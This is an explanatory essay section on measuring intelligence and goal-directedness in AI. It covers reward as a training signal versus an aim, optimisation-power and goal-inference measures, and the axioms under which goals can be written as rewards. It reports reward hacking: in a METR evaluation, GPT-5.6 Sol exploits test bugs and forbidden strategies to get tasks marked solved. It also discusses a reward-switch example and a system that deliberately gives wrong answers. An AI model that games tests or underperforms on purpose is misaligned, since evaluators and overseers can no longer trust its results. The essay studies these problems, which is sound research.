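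A second experiment, with 51 people, used images of simple figures that differed in shape, colour and fill. In some blocks, one feature identified all the goals (every goal might be a filled figure, for example). In others, people needed all three features to tell goals from nongoals. Both kinds of block had the same number of goal images, but people were more accurate when one feature was enough. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people compress their goals into a simple rule, which they can apply without much effort. On this account, a person calculates the reward for each outcome, and the calculation competes with learning for the same limited memory.

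Goals can also affect the brain signals that researchers attribute to reward. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, asked people to pick either the best or the worst of several options. In most earlier experiments, people looked for the best option, so the most rewarding choice was also the one that fitted the task. When Frömer and colleagues separated the two, fit with the task influenced choices and brain activity more than reward did, although they also found distinct signals of expected reward.

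These studies support the view that people's reward signals are computed internally and depend on their goals, but they are not evidence that people can be scored on goals they choose themselves. The experimenters selected the images that McDougle's participants and those of Molinaro and Collins worked towards, and decided which key was correct in the key-pressing task. The participants converted an instruction into a reward. Legg and Hutter thought this method of setting goals was too demanding for most machines.

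### A training signal or an aim

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent predicts how much reward each plan will bring and picks the plan with the most. Singh and colleagues' agents use reward differently. After each action, Q-learning adjusts a number in a table:

new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (reward + γ · best estimate for the next state)

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. To act, the agent looks up the action with the highest estimate in the table. Reward has shaped those estimates, but the agent does not represent the reward signal as something to obtain.

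Suppose opening a lock always gives a reward of 0.7, and a switch beside the keypad sets the reward to 1. For simplicity, let γ be 0 and α be 0.1. An agent that has learned to open the lock estimates the value of doing so at 0.7 and the value of pressing the switch, which it has never tried, at 0. Each press raises the switch's estimate, which passes 0.7 after 12 presses. If the agent explores at random and presses the switch once in 1,000 rounds, this takes about 12,000 rounds. If training stops earlier, the agent will keep opening locks. Ring and Orseau's planner, in contrast, would press the switch without having tried it before, once it was about 77% sure what the switch did.

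Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, drew a general conclusion from this distinction in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, and that we shouldn't assume the trained system will want reward. A system rewarded for opening locks may end up wanting to open locks, or something else that went along with opening them during training.

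The philosopher Timothy Schroeder holds a related view about animals, that a reward is essentially whatever produces a learning signal, and that pleasure and pursuit are its usual effects. Tan defends this view in *Can machines have desires?* and describes two experiments that each lacked one of these effects. In the first, rats heard a tone and then received electrical stimulation of their dopamine-producing regions. Their hearing became better tuned to that tone, although they had done nothing to obtain the stimulation. In the second, hospitalised heroin users pressed a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes for a dose of morphine that they rated as worthless. Schroeder's view also implies that we desire the thing our brain treats as a reward, such as food, and not the signal in the brain.

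One reply to Turner is that the switch example works only if the agent explores too little. With enough exploration, Q-learning finds the policy that earns the most reward, and the agent ends up pressing the switch constantly. For practical purposes it then pursues reward, whatever its Q-table represents. Another reply is that a system that understands how its own training works could work out what the switch does without pressing it. If pressing it brings more reward, training will favour systems inclined to press it.

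But an agent can understand the switch without wanting to press it. An agent that already cares about opening locks may avoid the switch because pressing it would change what the agent cares about, much as people who have never tried heroin avoid it partly because they know it could change what they want. So it matters what the system wanted before it understood its training, and neither side can settle that from the definition of reward. Turner's argument seems right as a warning against inferring an agent's aims from its training signal. But some trained systems may still aim at reward, and the argument doesn't apply to AIXI, which is defined to aim at reward.

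An agent that wants reward and one that has merely learned to use the switch look alike to a tester, because both get a high score without doing the task.

### Three estimates for one model

The problem arose in practice when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

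METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic harness. The result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

| Detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
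| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The same set of attempts can give very different success rates depending on how we count cheating. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves two properly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if we discard the six tasks where it cheated.

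Counting cheating as success amounts to scoring an agent on the reward it received, and gives an estimate far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if we want to know how often the model does the work as instructed. But this may underestimate what the model could do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly.

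Discarding the attempts that involved cheating assumes that the remaining tasks are representative. They were not, because METR was left with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the confidence interval is almost 900 times the lower end.

The choice also affects comparisons between models. According to Transformer, an estimate of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while one of over 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

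METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, but METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

GPT-5.6 Sol could get a task marked as solved by exploiting the test, so it did not need a delusion box to falsify its own inputs. We can't tell from the figures whether it was aiming for a high score or repeating habits that training had reinforced. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate of cheating depends partly on the test.

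## Measures that infer the agent's own goal

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, argues against scoring intelligence by a fixed goal. Her example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which makes more of them than every factory in the world. A test that rewards staples would give it a score of zero, but making few staples doesn't make it stupid. She thinks Legg and Hutter's measure has the same weakness, because getting reward is also a fixed goal and an agent may be very effective at something else.

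An agent may score poorly on an externally supplied reward because it is pursuing something else. One response is to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour and score it on that goal. But every policy is optimal for some utility function, so an observer who can choose any goal can give any agent a perfect score. A measure of this kind therefore has to limit which goals the observer can choose.

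### Counting outcomes

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asks how small a target the agent has hit. We rank all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and count those that are at least as good as the actual one:

optimisation power = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one)

If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent gets its favourite, its optimisation power is log₂(1,024), or 10 bits. If it gets its eighth favourite, eight outcomes are at least as good, so its optimisation power is log₂(1,024/8), or 7 bits. The four-digit lock example used the same arithmetic to award points for difficult goals, but there the agent announced its goal.

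With these measures, the observer has to infer the agent's preferences. Suppose 30 coin tosses produce an irregular pattern. If a mind wanted exactly that pattern, it exerted 30 bits of optimisation power, but nothing suggests that a mind was involved. Yudkowsky's answer is to attribute a goal only when stating what the agent wants and how powerful it is takes fewer bits than the statement saves in describing what happens.

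For example, suppose we watch agent B at a series of locks whose codes we know. Without a theory about B, reporting the code on which it stops takes log₂(10,000), or about 13.3, bits per lock. The theory that B wants the lock open predicts this code every time. If the theory takes 200 bits to state, using it saves bits overall from the sixteenth lock onward. Agent A's supposed goal of entering 7301, 0448 and 9120 never saves any, because stating the goal takes as many bits as listing the codes.

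A goal also has to explain behavior better than simpler explanations do. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing. Goals are most useful when we can predict where an agent will end up but not how it will get there.

One of several objections from readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* involved two tasks, each requiring an output of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power. In the second, the output must play as a pleasant song. Many more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, even though composing a song is much harder than writing the few lines of code that solve the first task. Yudkowsky replied that an agent trying strings at random would find the first task harder, and that it looks easy to us because we see the short program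 at once. His reply defends the formula as a measure of results, but it also means that we can't infer from the score how much thought went into a result.

Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can then get many more of the things he wants than Einstein could, though he is no cleverer than before. A third reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads. Half the outcomes satisfy that goal, so the AI scores about one bit even if it vaporises the coin and then surrounds a star with machinery to check that the coin is gone.

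Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as bits in a single domain. This definition helps with the coin but less with the bank account, because money is useful in many domains.

The figure also depends on what would have happened anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, includes a default distribution of the outcomes we expect if the agent does nothing. If the best of the 1,024 outcomes would have occurred half the time without the agent, bringing it about counts as 1 bit rather than 10.

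### Counting policies

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, compares policies instead of outcomes. An agent scores highly on her measure if its goal is simple to state but every policy that achieves it as well is complicated. She calls the score goal-directed intelligence. A policy π has a score of at least g if we can find a utility function U and a prior ζ (a set of starting beliefs about the environment) such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

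K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

K is Kolmogorov complexity, ζ₀ is the simplicity-weighted prior that AIXI uses, and D is the relative entropy, which measures in bits how far ζ departs from ζ₀. If the goal takes 50 bits to state, the beliefs take 5 bits, and the shortest policy that does as well takes 1,000 bits, then g is 945.

The goal "do what this policy does" gets almost no credit. Any program for that utility function can be turned into a program for the policy by adding a short instruction that tries each action and takes the one that still scores 1. If the instruction takes 20 bits, K(π) is at most K(U) + 20. But π is itself one of the policies that do as well as π, so K(π) must also be at least K(U) + g. Therefore g can't exceed 20, however long the policy is.

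Contrived beliefs, such as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, are harder to exclude. Kosoy intends D to penalise them, but the penalty seems too weak as she defines it. A prior could give 99% of its weight to a contrived world that punishes every departure from π, and 1% to ζ₀. D would then be at most log₂(100), or about 7 bits, however complicated the contrived world is. No policy that departs from π in that world does as well under this prior, so if π is an arbitrary list of actions that takes 1,000 bits to write down, its g could be above 900.

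Including the full description length of the prior in the measure would close this gap but create another problem. Once we have written down the goal and the beliefs, "plan as well as possible" is a short program, so the best policy is never much more complex than the goal and beliefs together. Kosoy's original version avoids this by also counting computing time and memory. The rules of chess and the aim of winning fit on a page, and so does a program that searches every continuation, but that program would never finish in practice. A policy that plays well therefore counts as complex, because its program has to be either long or slow.

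As Kosoy claims, switching reference machines shifts g by at most a fixed number of bits, because g is a difference between program lengths. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the same switch multiplies the weights. This gives g an advantage for comparing agents whose scores are far apart. But a shift of 300 bits could still reverse the order of agents scoring 900 and 1,000, and a contrived machine can make the shift arbitrarily large.

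She gives no proof of this claim, and labels two others as conjectures. The first is that a random process is unlikely to produce a policy with a high g. The second is that an agent with a high g has a well-defined goal and well-defined beliefs, meaning that the policies that follow from any two explanations of its behaviour are nearly equally good. She later wrote that she thought her formal statement of the second conjecture was false, although another version might work. She also thinks it is possible to prove that high scores are rare among random policies.

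### Agent or device

A more modest approach is to ask whether a system has a goal at all. In *Agents and Devices*, Laurent Orseau and colleagues give equal initial probability to the hypotheses that a system is a device and that it is an agent. A device reacts to its inputs by a fixed rule, apart from occasional deviations, while an agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for it. They then use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities according to how well each hypothesis predicts the system's behaviour.

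The test uses a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules, even without deviations. An agent has one of only four goals, each to reach a particular balloon.

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
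| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route still favours the agent explanation, because the balloon was hard to reach and the triangle probably would not have got there by following a simple rule. The random walk fits neither explanation well, but the method allows only those two.

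The result depends on which goals the observer allows. In another test, the triangle headed towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The method strongly favours the device explanation if an agent must keep the same goal throughout, and the agent explanation if the goal can change. When the triangle followed the walls, the method classed it as a device, but "stay away from walls" was not among the four goals.

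Sutton's question about the thermostat remains undecided, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple explanations. The goal explanation has a clearer advantage for the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without looking ahead. Describing that part as a device takes an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

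The comparison is hard to keep fair for arbitrary programs. A device description can include a planner, so treating a system as an agent shortens its description by at most the length of that planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. But the agent explanation is not penalised for the time spent planning, so almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. Whether a system is classified as an agent may therefore depend on how the observer sets these penalties.

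### How strongly behaviour points to a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a scale. The scale measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The model of the mouse gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β describes how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes. The best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts the cheese 80% of the time. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the mouse's actual choice, minus the same average for random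 guessing:

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Multiplying the utilities by ten doesn't change the score, because a smaller β compensates. A system scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect, so agent A's goal of pressing a key would score 0.

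If the goal is unknown, the observer tries many utility functions and keeps the one that best predicts the system's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues define utility over chosen variables, such as the system's position on a grid, and exclude its actions so that the goal "do what this policy does" cannot be selected. Their measure depends on which variables the observer chooses. Including the actions gives every deterministic policy the maximum score, and omitting variables relevant to the system's goal may make the score misleadingly low. For this reason, they say it would not be very insightful to score a language model on the text it outputs.

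They tested the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. Scores fell as the agent acted at random more often. When they enlarged the target area, an agent with the best policy scored lower for that goal, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. Its score for an unknown goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target and so looked as if it wanted only those squares.

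The mouse that always finds the cheese gets the highest goal-directedness score possible in its task, but this shows only as much intelligence as the task requires. Scores also grow with the number of decisions. Ten independent choices between two options allow a maximum score of 6.9, so a simple agent in a long task can outscore a clever one in a short task.

### Ability and effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate inability from indifference by testing a model's abilities on small tasks and then checking whether it uses them in a larger one. They define goal-directedness as

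(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model should reach 17 cm given its measured abilities, and it builds 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is 0.75, because it gains 1.5 cm over random choices out of an expected 2 cm. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

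The tasks take place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. Averaging four measurements halves the typical error. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues use its errors in this test to simulate the towers it would build if it measured as carefully in the larger task.

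The other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers despite random disturbances and distracting text, and to do all this without knowing the heights beforehand. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each model 30 times on every task for each number of blocks.

Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built its towers without taking any. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the others when they also had to choose the arrangement.

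Goal-directedness differed from performance. On the task with disturbances, no model built perfect towers, but the two leading models scored very highly on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something more general than skill at one task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement did not close the gap between performance and ability. Conversation length did not explain the gap.

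The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model is also careless on the small tasks, the test underestimates its abilities and overestimates its effort. The goal also still comes from the tester's prompt, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that training may have given models other aims, such as finishing quickly, that compete with measuring blocks carefully. Their score measures how far a model pursued the tester's goal. A similar score could help explain the teenager's failure at the lock, but it wouldn't reveal that he likes the click of the keys.

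*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also tests an agent's abilities first, then changes its environment and gives it tasks with several goals. Neither intermediate goals nor changes that left a task equally difficult disrupted the agent's pursuit of its goal. But irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour, so an observer could mistake a distraction for something the agent wanted. The evaluation therefore also uses probes to try to read information about the goal from the model's internal activity before and after it reasons. MacDermott and colleagues had suggested that this kind of inspection might identify an agent's goals more reliably than behaviour alone.

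### Goals and mistakes

To infer a goal from imperfect behaviour, an observer has to decide which actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the observer cannot determine this from the behaviour, even with a preference for simple explanations.

They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and errors. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. At least four explanations therefore fit agent B's behaviour at the lock perfectly:

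| What B wants | How B plans |
|---|---|
| The lock open | It does what best achieves its goal |
| The lock shut | It does what worst achieves its goal |
| Nothing | It follows its routine whatever it wants |
| To press each key in its routine | It takes the action it wants most at each step |

Watching B for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows B's entire policy, and all four explanations still predict it exactly.

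Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the first explanation. Suppose the shortest program for B's policy takes 300 bits. A planner and a reward function are enough to compute the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than 300 bits. The last two explanations consist of the policy plus a short instruction, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The second only adds two minus signs to the first, so it is almost as simple as the first.

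The problem is worse for people. A sensible account of a person includes what she wants and which of her actions are mistakes, which is more information than the policy contains. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the sensible explanation to be longer than the absurd ones. They call these results semi-formal because the results hold only for a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has defined one. In a contrived language, the sensible explanation could be the shortest.

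A system that is supposed to help could do harm if it chooses the wrong explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, for any policy the system follows, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose. That reward function remains possible if the observations don't rule any out.

The measures of goal-directedness avoid the problem through assumptions about how agents make mistakes. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent usually chooses the best action and otherwise errs at random. MacDermott and colleagues assume that an agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. However, the second measure still doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. It allows β to be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score of 0.69 as one that always runs towards it.

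People's mistakes often follow a pattern. If someone wants to open a lock with the code 2105 but always presses 7 when she means 1, she never succeeds. An observer using a model that allows only random slips would conclude that she doesn't want the lock open. A friend would probably see the mistake, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share assumptions about goals and planning that they can't have derived from behaviour alone. An observer needs some such assumptions to infer an agent's goal, so the agent's score depends partly on which ones the observer chooses.

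Kosoy presents her conjecture about well-defined goals as opposing Armstrong's conclusion. One critic objected that two different utility functions can have the same optimal policy, so even if the conjecture is true, we could not use it to tell which one the agent has. Kosoy replied that the purpose is to produce behaviour that serves the unknown goal, which may not require identifying it. That might be enough for a helpful machine, at least if the agent it helps is highly intelligent.

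### Useful means as a common measure

Taylor's own proposal doesn't require identifying an agent's final goal. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would both seek energy, and might both build power stations. Researchers call aims like this convergent instrumental goals, because they are useful for almost any final goal. Taylor suggests, as a rough definition, that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve these goals. "Tends to" refers to performance across many environments, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, so that bad luck in one environment doesn't count against the agent.

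A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues gives some support to looking at the means an agent uses. If an agent can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. An observer can therefore find evidence of a plan for next year in what the agent does this week. But the nearer outcome depends on the plan, and it may not be energy or anything else that most agents want.

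Some final goals make instrumental goals pointless. An agent that wants to die as quickly as possible has no use for a power station, however cleverly it pursues its aim. An agent that values only the next few minutes would not build one either. Taylor accepts that both would count as relatively unintelligent. She adds that extreme patience can also be wasteful, since an agent might use all its resources on unlikely schemes to outlast the end of the universe.

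An agent's goal can also raise its score by accident. Taylor imagines agents that believe in Newton's physics and want to arrange matter in patterns that happen to be working quantum computers. They would acquire a very useful tool without understanding it, while agents with the same abilities but different goals would not acquire it.

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* treats acquiring power as a consequence of pursuing goals, not as the definition of pursuing them, and says that an intelligent agent could in principle refrain from acquiring any. Taylor's measure would underrate such an agent. It would also overrate the village idiot with the bank password, unless the tester gave every agent the same starting resources. Scoring every agent by the energy it collects also makes energy an external reward, though one with the advantage that most agents want it anyway.

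An agent with a one-shot task, such as answering a single mathematics question, can't use energy or money that it acquires afterwards. Taylor replied to this objection that longer interactions matter more for the risks and uses of AI, and that answering questions may need a different measure. If we scored answers for accuracy, a system that deliberately gave wrong answers would look unintelligent even if it knew the right ones, like the paperclip maximiser in a test that rewards staples.

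## The conditions under which a goal can be written as a reward

Legg and Hutter's measure, like most measures that infer an agent's own goal, represents a goal as a number. In "Settling the Reward Hypothesis", Bowling and colleagues ask which goals can be represented this way. They replace each phrase of Sutton's claim with a precise assumption and prove exactly which goals a reward can express under those assumptions, without confirming or refuting the claim itself.

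### Turning the sentence into assumptions

Bowling and colleagues use "goals and purposes" to mean preferences between histories. Chance can affect what happens, so the preferences have to cover probability distributions over histories, such as a 30% chance that a lock opens on the first try and a 70% chance that it stays shut. The preferences don't refer to the environment. The lock's owner can prefer it open without knowing how it works, and leave the agent to figure that out.

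Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) explain in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* why a weaker notion of a goal would make the hypothesis trivial. If a goal were just a fixed rule for choosing an action in each state, we could express it by giving a reward of 1 for every action that follows the rule and −1 for every other action. Preferences are harder to express as a reward because they also rank imperfect agents against each other.

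The next assumption ranks policies by the histories they produce. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its history so far is always at least as good as the other's. If the goal is the plain total, the explorer from the first section ranks above the quick agent, because it eventually catches up and never falls behind again. The rule leaves some pairs of policies unranked, such as one that earns 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on and one that earns 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, because the lead changes at every step.

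For the "cumulative sum", Bowling and colleagues let the discount factor vary from step to step. Each reward is multiplied by the discount factors of all the steps before it:

V = E[r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + …]

If every discount factor is 1, the total is a plain sum of the rewards. If every factor is the same number below 1, the total is the ordinary discounted sum. A factor of 0 at the end of a game means that later rewards don't count. Together, the rewards and discount factors have to rank policies in the same order as the goal does.

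### The four axioms

The word "expected" connects the hypothesis to a much older theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four conditions, or axioms, under which a person's preferences amount to maximising the average of some number. Here A, B and C are distributions over histories, but the axioms can apply to distributions over anything.

- **Completeness.** For any A and B, either A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both. Someone choosing between an apple and a banana may want one more than the other or may not mind which, but can't say that the two are impossible to compare.
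- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice must prefer tea to juice.
- **Independence.** A is at least as good as B exactly when a chance p of A, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of B, with C otherwise. This must hold for every C and every p above 0 and below 1. Suppose one coin gives you an apple for heads and chocolate for tails, and another coin of the same weight gives you a banana for heads and chocolate for tails. If you prefer apples to bananas, you must prefer the first coin.
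- **Continuity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some chance of A, with C otherwise, is exactly as good as B. If you like apples best and chocolate least, there must be some gamble between the two that you would just as soon have as a banana.

By the theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose average ranks all distributions in order of preference. The utilities come from the break-even points. Suppose an apple has a utility of 1 and a chocolate has a utility of 0. If you are indifferent between a banana and a 70% chance of an apple with a chocolate otherwise, the banana has a utility of 0.7, and a fair coin flip between an apple and a banana has an average utility of 0.85.

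Only the zero point and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) concludes from this that no objective can be equivalent to both an expected utility and a non-expected utility. So a goal that breaks one of the axioms cannot be rescaled into an expected utility.

### A reward that may need the whole history

These four axioms are already enough to define a reward. They guarantee a utility function over histories, and the reward at each step can be the change in utility, as in the example of the friend who wants the player to end the evening with more wins than losses.

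The converse also holds, at least for interactions of a fixed length. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) shows that a reward that may depend on the whole history can express a goal if and only if the goal satisfies the four axioms. If we allow such rewards, the reward hypothesis requires no more of a goal than von Neumann and Morgenstern did. The paper also shows that a goal may have a best policy even if no reward can express it.

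Such a reward again has the drawback that it may require a complete record of the history. An evening of 20 rounds, each won or lost, has 1,048,576 possible histories, and a utility function can assign an unrelated number to each.

### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues therefore look for the extra condition that makes possible a Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the latest step. Their condition concerns how much better one future is than another, so they first need a way to express that difference using preferences alone.

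Suppose you prefer A to B by exactly as much as you prefer C to D. Then the utilities satisfy u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), so u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). Halving both sides shows that a fair coin flip between A and D is exactly as good as one between B and C. We can check this by asking which flip you prefer, without mentioning utility. If one gap is a multiple of the other, the same test works with a biased coin.

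The new axiom, temporal γ-indifference, applies this to a step t that comes before either of two futures, A or B. It requires every step to have a discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, these two gambles are equally good:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B alone otherwise
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A alone otherwise

Putting t in front of any two futures multiplies the gap between them by γ(t), so the gap stays the same if γ(t) is 1. Suppose you have an equal chance of a concert or an evening of housework, and a bus ride has to come before one of them. If γ is 1 for the bus ride, you don't mind which one it delays, even if you much prefer the concert.

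The Markov Reward Theorem says that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are rewards r(t) and discount factors γ(t) such that the average of the following utility ranks every distribution correctly:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

To derive the formula from the axiom, let the empty history have utility 0, let r(t) be the utility of t on its own, and set A to h and B to the empty history. The first gamble then has utility u(t followed by h)/(1 + γ(t)), and the second has utility (r(t) + γ(t) · u(h))/(1 + γ(t)). By the axiom these are equal, so multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives the formula. Conversely, the formula implies that u(t followed by h) − γ(t) · u(h) is the same for every h, which rearranges into the axiom.

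Suppose there are two possible steps. Step x pays 1 and halves the value of everything after it, so r = 1 and γ = 0.5. Step y pays nothing and leaves the value of the future unchanged, so r = 0 and γ = 1. Then

u(xx) = 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

u(xy) = 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

To check the axiom, let t = x, A = x and B = y. The first gamble gives xx with probability 2/3 and y with probability 1/3, so it is worth 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 0 = 1. The second gives xy with probability 2/3 and x with probability 1/3, so it is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 = 1. The two gambles are equally good, as the axiom requires.

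Four numbers are enough to give a utility to every history of x's and y's, however long. The rewards are unique apart from their scale, so we can multiply them all by ten but can't add 1 to each. A single x is worth 1 and yy is worth 0. If we added 1 to both rewards, x and yy would both be worth 2, and the preference for x would disappear.

The friend's goal violates the new axiom. She gives a utility of 1 to a win, 0 to a loss, and 0 to a win followed by a loss, because the player is then no longer ahead. But the formula gives a win followed by a loss a utility of 1 + γ × 0 = 1, for any discount factor γ. So no reward that depends only on whether the latest round was won or lost can express her goal.

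### Finding the reward

If someone's preferences satisfy the five axioms, the reward is not hard to find in principle. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that sorts the possible steps, along with each step taken twice, from worst to best. It then uses break-even gambles to measure how far apart they are, and calculates the rewards and discount factors from the results.

The algorithm would find that x is worth 1 and xx is worth 1.5, so x has a discount factor of 0.5. Comparing y with yy doesn't determine y's discount factor, because both are worth 0 for any discount factor. We therefore also need a mixed history such as yx. Its utility is 1, the same as that of x alone, so y has a discount factor of 1.

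The number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps. But each break-even gamble requires the person to state, consistently, the exact odds at which a bad history and a good one balance. The owner of a lock may know what she wants and still be unable to say whether a 62% chance of it is better than a guaranteed alternative.

### One discount factor is not always enough

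Reinforcement learning usually applies the same discount factor to every step. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a seemingly rational goal that a fixed discount factor can't represent. An agent walks forever along the side of a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path forever has a utility of 50, the middle path 0, and the low path 100.

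Pitis also assigns utilities to routes on which the agent jumps. The following figures reproduce his result.

| Starting path | Jumps down to the low path without delay | Walks one step first, then jumps down | Stays forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Middle | 80 | 70 | 0 |

With a fixed discount factor γ, one step along the middle path must have a reward of 70 − 80γ, because adding that step before a path with utility 80 gives a path with utility 70. Staying on the middle path forever earns this reward at every step, for a total of (70 − 80γ)/(1 − γ). By the same reasoning, staying on the high path is worth (60 − 70γ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the middle path is worth −20 and the high path −30. The middle path is worth 10 more for every γ below 1, although it was supposed to be worth 50 less.

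Using different discount factors for different steps solves the problem. For example, a step along the middle path can have a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.875, while a step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5. Walking one step first is worth 0 + 0.875 × 80 = 70 on the middle path and 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 on the high path. Staying forever is worth 0 on the middle path and 50 on the high path.

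Pitis derives discount factors of this kind from seven axioms. Four are versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The other three require, roughly, that the agent doesn't care what it would have done in situations that can't arise, that its plans before an action agree with its preferences after it, and that its plans make less and less difference the further ahead they apply.

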